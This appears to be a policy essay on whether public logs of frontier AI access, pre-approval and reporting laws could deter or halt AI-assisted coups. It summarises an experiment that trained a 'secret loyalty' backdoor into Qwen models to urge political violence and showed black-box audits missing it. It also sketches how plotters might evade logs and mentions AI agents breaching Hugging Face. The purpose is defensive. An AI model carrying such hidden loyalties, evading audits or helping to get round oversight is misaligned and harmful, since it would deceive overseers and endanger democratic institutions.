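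Steckler also expects armies to be slow to hand control to AI. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler's paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid change the Pentagon wants. It also notes that AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones are already changing the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East, which suggests that armies at war adopt new technology faster.

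Steckler concedes that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but a takeover would have to overcome all of them. If five steps were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. But the steps may not be independent, because the intelligence explosion that Cotra describes would make several of them easier at once. It would produce better hacking tools and weapons, and put more pressure on armies to adopt them.

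A human plotter also has advantages that an AI system acting alone would lack. President Yoon was already commander-in-chief and could order troops to parliament. A coup also does not require control of 750 foreign bases if the plotters can seize the capital and keep everyone else from intervening. Steckler's objections therefore apply mainly to scenarios in which somebody hacks an army or replaces it with robots. They are weak when applied to an elected leader who uses AI to plan a conventional coup, find legal pretexts or deceive commanders.

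If Steckler is right about the pace of change, replacing soldiers will take many years, and legislatures will see the contracts and budgets. During those years, plotters will still need human soldiers, who can refuse. That makes a coup within hours by an obedient machine army unlikely in the near future, at least in the United States. Slow adoption seems less reassuring about secret loyalties, because an army that adopts AI slowly and carefully could still adopt a model that has one.

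### An experiment with secret loyalties

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how easily auditors could find such a loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen, a language model that anyone can download, to favour a particular politician. Each model was meant to encourage political violence, sabotage or terrorism when a user held extreme views that would help this politician if acted on. Otherwise it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

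The training data consisted of 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, the assistant encouraged an extremist whose actions would help the chosen politician. In others, it refused because the user was not an extremist or because a different politician would have benefited. These refusals taught the model when to behave normally. In new conversations, the trained models encouraged extremists who would help the chosen politician about 70% of the time. They also encouraged users in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold extreme views, and in at most 1% where a different politician would have benefited. A model trained without the refusals encouraged users in about 20% of the conversations where it was meant to refuse.

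Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty without examining the models' internal workings. Their five techniques included asking the model directly, writing the first words of its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
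|---|---|
| A model can have a hidden objective | 0% |
| A model can be secretly loyal to somebody | 0% |
| The same, and what sets the loyalty off | 0% |
| A model can be secretly loyal to somebody, and the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on technique and model |

An automated auditor called Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, did little better. Unless it was told both who the politician was and what triggered the loyalty, it could not reliably tell the trained models from untrained ones. With this information, it elicited loyal answers in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, because extreme questions sometimes draw extreme answers from any model.

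Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger diluted the harmful conversations with ordinary ones to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data, and training on each mixture still produced the loyalty. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked it to rate how worrying each one was. Of the conversations that got the highest rating, five out of seven were from the harmful set in the 12.5% mixture, three out of five in the 6.25% mixture and one out of three in the 3.125% mixture.

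These counts are very small, and they measure how often the highest rating was correct, not how many harmful conversations the monitor missed. A random sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 harmful conversations respectively, so the monitor probably gave the top rating to at most half of the harmful ones. Still, Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

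The data was easier to check than the finished model because anyone reading it could find an assistant urging violence that would help a named politician. Someone questioning the model had to guess both the politician's name and the kind of user that triggered the loyalty. Testing 200 politicians with 50 kinds of user, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 200,000 conversations.

A real plotter might do better than the experimenters, who used small models. Lamerton and Roger expect that somebody with better data could train a loyalty that works in more situations. They also cite research suggesting that training data can pass on a trait without containing any suspicious examples, which would defeat this kind of check. But auditors who can examine a model's internal workings might succeed where questioning failed, though the experiment did not test this.

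An entry in a frontier-access log would show only that somebody had trained a model, which engineers at AI companies do every day. An investigator could still use the entry to work out which training data to ask for, but this would help only if the plotter had not deleted or replaced the data.

### Three hypothetical cases

The three plots below are invented, but the delays come from real cases. The first result for each plot uses fairly favourable assumptions, and the second changes one of them.

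| | Covert preparation | Exclusive access | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 180 days | 168 hours | 3 hours |
| Publication and notice delays | 49 days (DigiNotar) | 78 hours (older web log, then Cloudflare) | A few minutes (South Korea) |
| Decision and enforcement delays | 5 days (DigiCert) | 19½ hours (Fina) | About 2½ hours (South Korea) |
| First result | 126 days to spare | About 70 hours to spare | Less than half an hour to spare |
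| Changed assumption | Notice takes as long as it did with Fina: 563 days | Cut-off takes as long as it did at DigiCert: 120 hours | Machines close parliament in half an hour |
| Second result | 388 days late | 30 hours late | About 2 hours late |

A seizure of power could follow months of covert preparation. In one hypothetical case, the chief executive of an AI company trains a hidden loyalty into the model that the company uses to build its other models. This happens on 1 January. On 30 June the army puts one of those later models in charge of the drones that guard the capital. That is the point of no return, because even if the executive plans to wait, they could give the decisive order as soon as they learned that somebody had found the loyalty.

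In this case, the outcome depends on the notice delay, and the response succeeds if somebody recognises the training run as illegitimate within 175 days. DigiNotar's 49 days would be quick enough, but a victim raised the alarm there after seeing a browser warning. Fina's certificates had no known victims, and neither would a secret loyalty before the coup, so Fina's 563 days is the closer comparison. To notice sooner, somebody would have to check the training data without waiting for a complaint.

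Even five days may be too few for the rest of the response. Closing the executive's account would not remove the loyalty from models that already had it. The company would have to withdraw every affected model, including some that customers depended on. It might not know which models those were, whereas DigiCert had a list of its faulty certificates.

Suppose a defence minister has exclusive access to an unreleased hacking model for a week. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the minister starts using it to look for a way into the army's communications, planning to send false orders through them at 9 a.m. the following Monday. The log publishes the entry after 24 hours, and a stranger posts about it at once. As in the Cloudflare case, the post takes 54 hours to reach somebody who can tell that the work is unauthorised, by which time it is 3 p.m. on Thursday. If the company then acts as quickly as Fina did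 in revoking its certificates, it cuts off access by 10:30 a.m. on Friday.

This works only if someone outside the plot can cut off the minister's access and does so despite objections. If the minister claims the work is vital to national security and gets a delay like the one DigiCert gave its customers, the access ends at 3 p.m. on the Tuesday after the false orders. A log that published within a minute would save almost a day, but the response would still come about six hours late.

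The notice delay in this example is also optimistic because it assumes that a stranger spots the entry immediately. OpenAI got its decisive alert more than eight days after its agents first breached Hugging Face. The lead time could be shorter too. If the model found a weakness on Wednesday and the minister used it that evening, the company's response on Friday would be too late.

In one scenario, a president declares an emergency on television at 10 p.m. and orders the armed forces to close parliament. Human troops need three hours to do this. If lawmakers respond as quickly as South Korea's did, they vote to end the emergency after about two and a half hours, and the troops leave before finishing.

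The result depends on who or what carries out the order. In Seoul, 150 lawmakers took about an hour and a half to reach parliament, and soldiers who might have kept them out held back. If obedient drones closed the building by 10:30 p.m., most lawmakers would never get in, and no vote would take place. The log would provide no extra warning, because the president would already have announced the emergency on television. It could help only if it had recorded earlier misuse, such as the president's staff using a restricted model to rehearse the attack on parliament.

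An AI company that ran the drones' software might be able to switch them off. OpenAI aims to stop its own tests within about an hour of the most severe alerts, but a shutdown that took an hour would come half an hour too late here. The company's staff would also have to decide within that hour to disobey the president.

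## Whether later exposure deters

Whether a log deters someone from trying to seize power depends on what they hope to gain, how bad failure would be for them, and whether the log would expose the attempt while others could still punish it.

### A would-be usurper's calculation

Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État*, assume that coup plotters weigh costs and benefits, as the economist Gary Becker assumed criminals do. A plotter compares life without a coup to the expected value of attempting one:

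*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the net benefit of success, and *C* is the payoff from failure, which is negative.

Suppose, for illustration, that a plotter values life without a coup at 0, a successful coup at 100 and a failed one at −100, and that the chance of success is 60%. (This chance is slightly optimistic, since only about half of past attempts succeeded.) The expected value of an attempt is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so the plotter goes ahead.

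A log that is certain to expose the plot the day after it succeeds does not deter a winner who controls the courts and the police, because nobody can impose a penalty. The attempt is still worth 20. Exposure matters only if the winner might later lose control. If the exposed winner has a 10% chance of falling from power and suffering the same fate as a failed plotter, the attempt is worth 8. At about 17%, it is worth nothing. A sitting leader may have less to fear from later exposure than a rebel officer, since *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a self-published study, finds that leaders last longer after self-coups than after ordinary coups.

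Exposure before the point of no return reduces the chance of success itself. If the log has a 20% chance of revealing the plot early enough for somebody to stop it, the chance of success drops from 60% to 48%. The attempt is then worth −4, so the plotter gives up.

The result also depends heavily on how much the plotter values winning. The table uses the same 60% chance of success and the same loss of 100 from failure.

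| Value of success | Lowest acceptable chance of success | Chance of timely exposure needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | None, since 60% is already too low |
| 100 | 50% | 17% |
| 300 | 25% | 58% |
| 900 | 10% | 83% |

The opportunists Forethought describes would be near the top of this table. Someone who expected AI to secure their rule permanently might be at the bottom or beyond it, and hardly any log could deter them.

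A plotter who would lose a lot by doing nothing is also harder to deter. According to *Coup d’état continues to surge as the African Union and regional bodies* (Dersso and Shewadeg, 2025), Guinea-Bissau's leader orchestrated a coup in November 2025 to avoid losing an election. If doing nothing is worth −40 to such a leader, because defeat might lead to prosecution, the chance of timely exposure needed for deterrence in the second row rises from 17% to 50%.

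The penalty for failure also varies. President Yoon received a life sentence, and Christian Malanga, who led an attack on the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in May 2024, died in the shootout. But The Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* points out that some plotters escape punishment and that a conviction does not always end a political career. In the model, doubling the loss from failure to 200 would deter the first plotter without any log, but real offenders seem to respond much less to harsher penalties than the model implies.

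Some evidence suggests that plotters consider their chances. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* estimates that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts a coup. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes of coups in more than three million regressions, using monthly data on 164 countries. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence were most consistently associated with coups. The researchers suggest that a recent coup encourages plotters by showing that organising one is possible. Neither study measures fear of exposure directly.

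### Inspection games and covert adversaries

Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the Cold War. In an *inspection game*, an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone with a reason to break the rules. Suppose a factory saves 10 by dumping waste illegally but pays a penalty of 40 if an inspector comes that day. If the inspector comes with probability *q*, the factory's expected gain from dumping is 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q*, which is positive when *q* is below 20%.

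If the factory always obeyed, the inspector could save money by staying at home, and the factory would then start dumping. So neither side can settle on a fixed choice, and both act at random. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that inspection games typically have a "mixed equilibrium" of this sort. In the factory's case, the inspector visits 20% of the time, just enough to make dumping no better than obeying.

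*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends an older game by Melvin Dresher in which the inspector has fewer visits than there are days. The violator can count the visits, and so can safely break the rule on any day after the last one. A plotter who knew that a frontier-access log had only a few competent readers might wait until they were on holiday. The paper also covers the case in which both sides are worse off when a violation is caught than when the rule is obeyed, so the inspector would rather deter violations than catch them.

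*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) surveys other versions of the model, in which inspectors raise false alarms, miss violations or have to detect them within a set time. In one, a violator can make a side payment to escape exposure. These models cover many of the difficulties of reading a log, including some of the delays.

Cryptographers have a related idea, the *covert adversary*, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell introduced it in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* for situations where people who distrust each other compute something together from private information, such as companies finding the highest bid in an auction without revealing the other bids. Protecting against participants who will cheat even if they will be caught takes a lot of computation, while faster methods assume that everyone follows the instructions. Aumann and Lindell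 wanted something in between.

Aumann and Lindell's protocol uses encrypted copies of the computation. One participant prepares two copies, and the other opens one at random to check it. A cheater who has tampered with one copy gets caught half the time. If there are ten copies and nine are opened, the chance rises to 90%. Aumann and Lindell call this probability the *deterrence factor*. A cheater who isn't caught might still learn the other side's secrets, but they expect the risk of embarrassment, bad press or exclusion to deter most people.

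Their definition applies the probability of detection to each attempt to cheat, because a person who cheats in only 1% of sessions can be caught in at most 1% of them. If each illegitimate session had an independent 20% chance of detection, a plotter who needed ten would face an 89% chance of being caught, compared with 20% for a plotter who needed only one. The definition also requires the protocol itself to identify the cheater. Aumann and Lindell rejected a definition that relied on honest participants analysing the messages for signs of cheating, since they might have no efficient way to do it. A frontier-access log relies on its readers to do that kind of analysis.

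*Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that proves cheating. The victim can publish it or take it to a judge, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent person. The paper argues that even a small chance of detection would then be enough to deter cheating, because cheaters would fear public humiliation or legal consequences.

These models assume that punishment follows detection. Dresher's game ends when the inspector discovers the violation, and the cryptographers' certificate is useful because the cheater does not control the judge. If the factory's owner also ran the agency that collected fines, dumping would be worth 10 however often the inspector came. Iklé made the same objection to arms control treaties. The models still apply to a plotter before the point of no return, while there are independent judges, but not to one who has already taken power.

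### Certainty, severity and speed of punishment

Criminologists have much better data on crime than anyone has on coups. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of this research, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary's (2017) review of the economics literature, likewise found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences.

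Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing:

- A randomised trial found that people were much more likely to pay overdue court fines if they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people with two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one.
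- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicides compared with similar cities.
- Offending in Florida did not drop noticeably at 18, when punishment becomes much harsher.
- In a national survey, young men's estimate of their risk of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they became legal adults, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported.

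The findings on severity suggest that threatening coup plotters with longer sentences would achieve little, since they already risk life imprisonment or death. The finding on certainty is more encouraging for a log, but Nagin stresses that certainty has to lead to something unpleasant. The certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities that the police catch the offender, that prosecutors bring charges, that a court convicts and that it imposes a sentence. A log might raise the probability of being caught to nearly 100%, but plotters who seize power and control the prosecutors can reduce the probability of charges, and therefore of punishment, to zero.

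Nagin also distinguishes between police who act as "sentinels", preventing crimes by their presence, and police who catch offenders afterwards. Most of the evidence for deterrence concerns sentinels. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, doubling police patrols at the places with the most crime reduced calls about crime there by 6% to 13%. There is little evidence that faster responses to emergency calls or better investigations deter crime, and a log of past use is more like an investigation than a patrol. The type of crime also matters. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed less. Misuse of privileged AI access probably resembles fraud more than robbery, because an observer cannot recognise it at a glance.

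There is less evidence on the speed of punishment. Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues write in *Classical deterrence theory revisited* that deterrence studies only occasionally include it. When Dušek and Traxler (2024) surveyed crime researchers for *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, about 48% thought speed played a major role in deterrence, but more than half said that evidence was scarce or that they knew of none.

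Dušek and Traxler then measured the effect using speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. When the cameras were new, an administrative backlog delayed some of 14,250 speeding tickets by up to three months. Later, the researchers had the town's software process another 11,250 tickets in random order, so that some went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks. Drivers who received a ticket became 34% to 44% less likely to speed, and the change lasted. Delay had no detectable effect on this reduction, but drivers were 7% to 9% less likely to pay on time if the ticket had taken at least four weeks.

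An earlier programme in Hawaii seemed to show that swift punishment works well for people on probation. But it also changed the certainty and severity of punishment, and later trials of similar programmes did not reproduce its results.

These findings don't support the idea that a log must be fast to deter. But the drivers in Říčany knew the town could still collect the fine three months later. The study also measured how people behaved after a ticket, whereas a usurper may act only once. For a plotter, the delay matters mainly because it determines whether anyone can still punish the plot when it is exposed.

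### The African Union's threats against coup leaders

Sanctions against new military governments are a closer test, because neighbouring governments can impose them even after a general has taken power and controls the national courts. During the Cold War, outsiders generally recognised whoever held the capital, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023). In July 2000 the African Union's predecessor adopted the Lomé Declaration, under which it would suspend governments that took power illegally and give them six months to restore constitutional rule. If they failed to make progress, they would face measures such as travel bans and trade embargoes. A later charter barred coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to restore civilian government.

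Coups then became less common. Souaré's *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état* (2014) counted 88 successful military coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012. Of these, 63 happened before 1990 and 10 after the Lomé Declaration, or about 1.7 a year in the first period and 0.8 in the second. Powell, Reynolds and Chacha, writing for ACCORD, an African conflict-resolution organisation, report that coup attempts fell by nearly 60% from their level before the African Union, and by nearly 50% from their level in the years between the end of the Cold War and the African Union's creation. They also cite Souaré's finding that the African Union suspended every government that came to power in a coup between 2004 and 2012, and that half of these juntas were forced out.

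In the model, a 50% chance of losing power again would strongly deter the first plotter. Even if the ousted winner escaped prison and ended up with 0, the attempt would be worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. Later exposure could deter in the same way if it led outsiders to impose a penalty that the winner could not block.

It is less clear that the threat of sanctions caused the decline, because African politics was also becoming more open. Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014*, found a drop in coups larger than the one linked to the end of the Cold War. They also found that the African Union deterred coups no less effectively in countries where it should have had little leverage. Plotters may have cared about recognition as well as money, but we would also expect this result if something other than sanctions had caused the decline.

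The later increase in coups fits the view that enforcement matters. The African Union accepted the leaders of coups in Mauritania and Egypt once they had won elections, although in Egypt's case this went against its own rules. It treated the army's removal of Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe in 2017 as a resignation. It suspended Togo in 2005 after the army installed the late president's son, but did not call it a coup when Chad's army did the same in 2021. *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm* (2017) had already concluded that the new standards had not fully lived up to their promise. In 2021 Africa had more successful coups than in any year since 1999. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why aren’t sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* reports that the average rose from 0.8 a year to 1.8 in 2023, and that sanctions did not prevent repeated coups in Sudan, Mali and Burkina Faso. Dersso and Shewadeg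 argue that African organisations have inadvertently made coups worthwhile again.

Sanctions can also destabilise the country they target. Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État*, compared 156 countries between 1972 and 2013 and found that, after the Cold War, Western sanctions raised the probability of a coup in a given year by 1.7 percentage points. This is a substantial increase, since coups occurred in only about 3.5% of the country-years in the data. However, Langer studied sanctions already in force, whatever the reason for them, not the threat of sanctions against future plotters.

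These studies suggest that outside punishment can deter coups as long as it is credible, but the coups did not need exposing, since everyone knew who had taken power in Mauritania or Chad. A log might help more if a seizure were quiet, but foreign governments would still have to be willing and able to punish it. Gassebner and colleagues expect coups to be less attractive in countries that depend on foreign aid and trade. The African evidence comes largely from such countries, so it is weak evidence about a usurper in the United States or China, or one with AI that other countries could not match.

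### Deterring accomplices

A log might deter the people whose help a usurper needs more easily than it deters the usurper. An engineer who removes a model's safeguards, or an executive who approves the access, would share the punishment if the plot failed but receive only a small part of the gains if it succeeded. If the engineer values success at 10 and failure means a loss of 100, the engineer should refuse unless the chance of success is above 91%. Even if the leader has convinced the engineer that the plot is 95% certain to succeed, a 5% chance of timely exposure is enough to make refusing the better choice. A leader who faces the same loss but values success at 900, and who otherwise has a 60% chance of success, would be deterred only if the chance of timely exposure were above about 83%.

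Accomplices also have more to fear from exposure that leads to no trial. Nagin suggests that certainty deters partly through informal consequences, such as disapproval from friends and family or the loss of a career, which may be far worse than the legal penalty. Few engineers would want former colleagues to know they had helped prepare a coup. Foreign governments can also target individuals, as West African governments did when they froze the assets of Togo's coup leaders and banned them from travelling. An executive with a house and investments abroad might fear such sanctions even after a successful coup.

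The log would also make recruitment harder. Gassebner and colleagues describe a coup as a coordination problem in which plotters must secretly exchange information and reassure each other that they will take part. With a log, each recruit would have to consider that a colleague's entry might expose everyone. Anyone with doubts would have a reason to report the plot before the log revealed it. If this made each recruit 30% likely to refuse, independently of the others, a plot that needed ten recruits would have less than a 3% chance of getting them all.

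Later exposure can deter accomplices only if they know they are helping to seize power, and a minister could tell engineers that they were testing the army's defences. The leader could also promise them pardons, though these would be worthless if the plot failed. The log entry would also have to identify them in some way. If it gave only a job title shared by 200 people, an engineer might feel safe from the public, though not from an investigator with the company's records.

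Later exposure deters less when a plot needs fewer accomplices, and AI systems may replace many of them. If a plot needed none, the log would have to deter the leader alone, who has the most to gain. Somebody might still have to give the leader access or turn off the safeguards, so AI is unlikely to replace every accomplice at once. But as it replaced more of them, a seizure of power would become easier and the log would become a weaker deterrent.

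Fear of exposure could also make a plotter hurry. For example, a month of preparation might give a plot a 60% chance of success if it isn't exposed in time, but a 20% chance that it is, which leaves a 48% chance overall. Five days might give only a 50% chance of success if it isn't exposed in time, but a 2% chance that it is, which leaves 49%, so the plotter would choose five days. The log still reduces the chance of success from 60% to 49%, and a hurried plot may fail for other reasons. However, everyone else now has five days to respond instead of a month, and a plotter who values success at 300 would still go ahead.

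Others would look for a way round the log. Nagin reports that extra patrols did not simply move crime to neighbouring streets, and that crime fell in some of those streets too. This gives some hope that a log would not simply move impulsive misuse elsewhere, but a person planning a coup has more reason than a street robber to look for an alternative. The drivers in Říčany kept passing the cameras partly because avoiding them would have taken much longer. Similarly, a log would work only if the unlogged options were considerably worse. If a plotter had a 55% chance of success with a weaker, unlogged model, the log could never reduce the chance below 55%, however quickly people read it.

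## Recording and approving use before it takes effect

A plotter can evade a log by using an unlogged route to the model, or by acting before anyone reads the entries. An AI company could address both problems by allowing access to its most dangerous models only through a system that records each use before it runs. Other measures could shorten the remaining delays or force a plotter to reveal their intentions earlier. The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union don't require any of these measures. They mostly set deadlines for reporting an incident after a company has discovered it.

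### Shortening the four delays

Requiring each entry to be public before its session starts would remove the publication delay. The user would submit an entry, an outside organisation would copy and sign it, and the company's servers would run the model only after checking the signature. Merkle Tree Certificates would follow the same order for website certificates. Newer web logs already confirm entries in about a second, so researchers would hardly notice the wait. In the example of the defence minister who uses a hacking model for a week, the company would have about 94 hours to spare instead of 70.

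This works only if the servers cannot run the model without the check. The company could encrypt the weights and release the key only when the signature is valid. But engineers handle the unencrypted weights during training, and a chief executive might order an engineer to keep a copy. Forethought recommends security that holds even against senior executives, which security staff may struggle to provide because those executives appoint them.

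The notice delay is long when the people who see an entry can't tell whether it is legitimate, as with the certificates for 1.1.1.1. An entry for a hacking model could therefore name the systems the model will attack, and an automatic alert could go to whoever runs them. If the minister named the army's communications, the army's network staff would know at once whether they had agreed to a test. A plotter would name something else, so the company would also have to stop the model from reaching any system the entry doesn't name. That would hinder an attack over a network, but not an offline search for flaws in a copy of the army's software.

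Alerts should also go to several bodies outside the company, since a plotter might control one of them and another might lose the message, as Cloudflare did twice. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large AI developers to name a main contact and two substitutes for official inquiries. The bodies that receive alerts would need similar contacts, with someone on duty at weekends.

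Rules agreed in advance would shorten the decision delay, as South Korea's constitution did for its lawmakers. For example, the company might have to suspend a session as soon as a set number of outside bodies object. Suppose there are five bodies and 1,000 privileged sessions a day, and each body objects to 1% of legitimate sessions. Suppose also that the plotter controls two of the bodies, and that each of the other three has a 60% chance of objecting to the plotter's session.

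| Objections needed | Legitimate sessions suspended by mistake | Chance of suspending the plotter | Can the plotter's two bodies suspend an innocent user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 a day | 94% | Yes |
| 2 | 1 a day | 65% | Yes |
| 3 | 1 every 100 days | 22% | No |

These figures hold only if the bodies judge independently. In practice they would read the same entry and tend to make the same mistakes, so the rows would differ less. Requiring two objections looks like a fair compromise if a suspension delays one researcher by an afternoon, but it would be a bad rule if each suspension shut down a model that hospitals were using.

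The enforcement delay depends on who can cut off access. A company's engineers may hesitate to cut off their chief executive, who could also dismiss them. Instead, access could expire every four hours unless four of the five outside bodies signed a renewal. Any two bodies could then end access within four hours by refusing to sign, and the executive could not prevent this by giving orders inside the company. A court could still order the bodies to sign, just as one ordered DigiCert not to revoke a customer's certificates. A network failure that prevented renewal would also cut off access, even for legitimate work.

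### Lengthening the lead time

A waiting period would make users file a public request some days before a dangerous session. A plotter's request would be the first illegitimate act on record, so the whole wait would add to the lead time. Suppose the minister finds a weakness quickly and exploits it on Wednesday evening, 60 hours after starting. Without a waiting period, a response as slow as Cloudflare's and Fina's would take 73½ hours and arrive 13½ hours late, even with no publication delay. A 72-hour wait would extend the lead time to 132 hours, and the same response would arrive 58½ hours early.

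The wait must begin only once the request is complete, as it does with Compound's timelock. Otherwise it will give as little useful warning as Beanstalk's did. A request should specify the model version, its safeguards, its targets and its computing power, and any change should restart the wait. A similar wait before an army installs a new model would give inspectors time to check the training data for signs of a secret loyalty.

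Requiring several people to approve a use of AI in advance could stop a plot even if no outsider noticed it, because the approvers could refuse. Transparency after the fact does not provide that power. Whether the approvers would refuse depends largely on who chooses them. Suppose a company has 50 qualified approvers, and ten of them would do whatever the chief executive asked. An executive who can pick three approvers will always get approval. If the company draws three at random, the chance that all three come from those ten is about 0.6%.

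Random selection helps much less against a good cover story. If each honest approver believes the story 80% of the time, the request passes about 59% of the time. OpenAI's staff accepted an innocent explanation for the alert of 27 June even though no one was trying to deceive them. Approvers would do better if they had to check with the owner of the target system before agreeing.

Neither measure would suit everyday research, and people who had to wait three days for every session would look for ways around the rule. The measures make more sense for a few activities, such as running a hacking model without safeguards or copying a model's weights.

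### Reporting deadlines in current law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists its deadlines. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines for reporting incidents that involve these models.

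| Rules | Deadline for the company's report | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | "Critical safety incident" | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | "Critical safety incident" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Both states | 24 hours after discovery | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | As above |
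| EU, AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Serious incident | In force |
| EU, code of practice | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Voluntary |
| EU, code of practice | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Voluntary |
| EU, code of practice | 10 days | Death | Voluntary |
| EU, code of practice | 15 days | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Voluntary |

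All of these periods start when the company learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long it can take to notice one. If the minister's use of the hacking model counted as an incident and the company discovered it on the first day, California's 15-day deadline would fall eight days after the false orders. New York's 72-hour deadline would leave four days to respond before the orders.

But the minister's plot would probably not count in either state. Their laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, as any of the following:

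- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have evaded control, given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A plotter who personally directs a cyberattack is arguably providing that oversight. An executive with authorised access to the weights has not broken in, and a bloodless coup may not injure anyone. Both states also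 exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, and a president's lawyers would presumably argue that the president's use of AI was lawful.

The reporting duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, not to the officials or customers who use the models. The EU's AI Act also applies its duties to the company that supplies the model, and it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

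California's law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in either. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A similar break-in might well count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code, which does not require anyone to be hurt.

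The public would learn little from the state reports, because both laws exempt them from disclosure under public records rules. New York will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2028. People outside government would therefore never learn of an individual incident unless someone leaked the report or the company disclosed it. California's whistleblower protections might help expose a plot sooner. They cover certain employees who tell the authorities that the company has broken SB 53, or that there is a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

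These laws were not meant to stop coups. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and wants California to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could still override the states. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new reporting duties on developers, although one of its sponsors proposed in November to keep stricter state laws.

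### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before Congress would let the US government shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

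A 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model, end all access to it, or suspend a single account. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that such an incident had occurred and consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Disobeying the order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

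The draft would prevent a delay like DigiCert's by keeping the order in force while a company asks the Secretary to reconsider it. The company would have 48 hours to ask, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

The bill would be much less useful against a human plotter. A covered incident is one in which an AI system has interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, hidden something from its monitors, pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A hacking model that follows a minister's orders does none of these things. The company would have to be able to suspend an account that might be used to break the law, but the Secretary could not use the emergency power until a covered incident had occurred.

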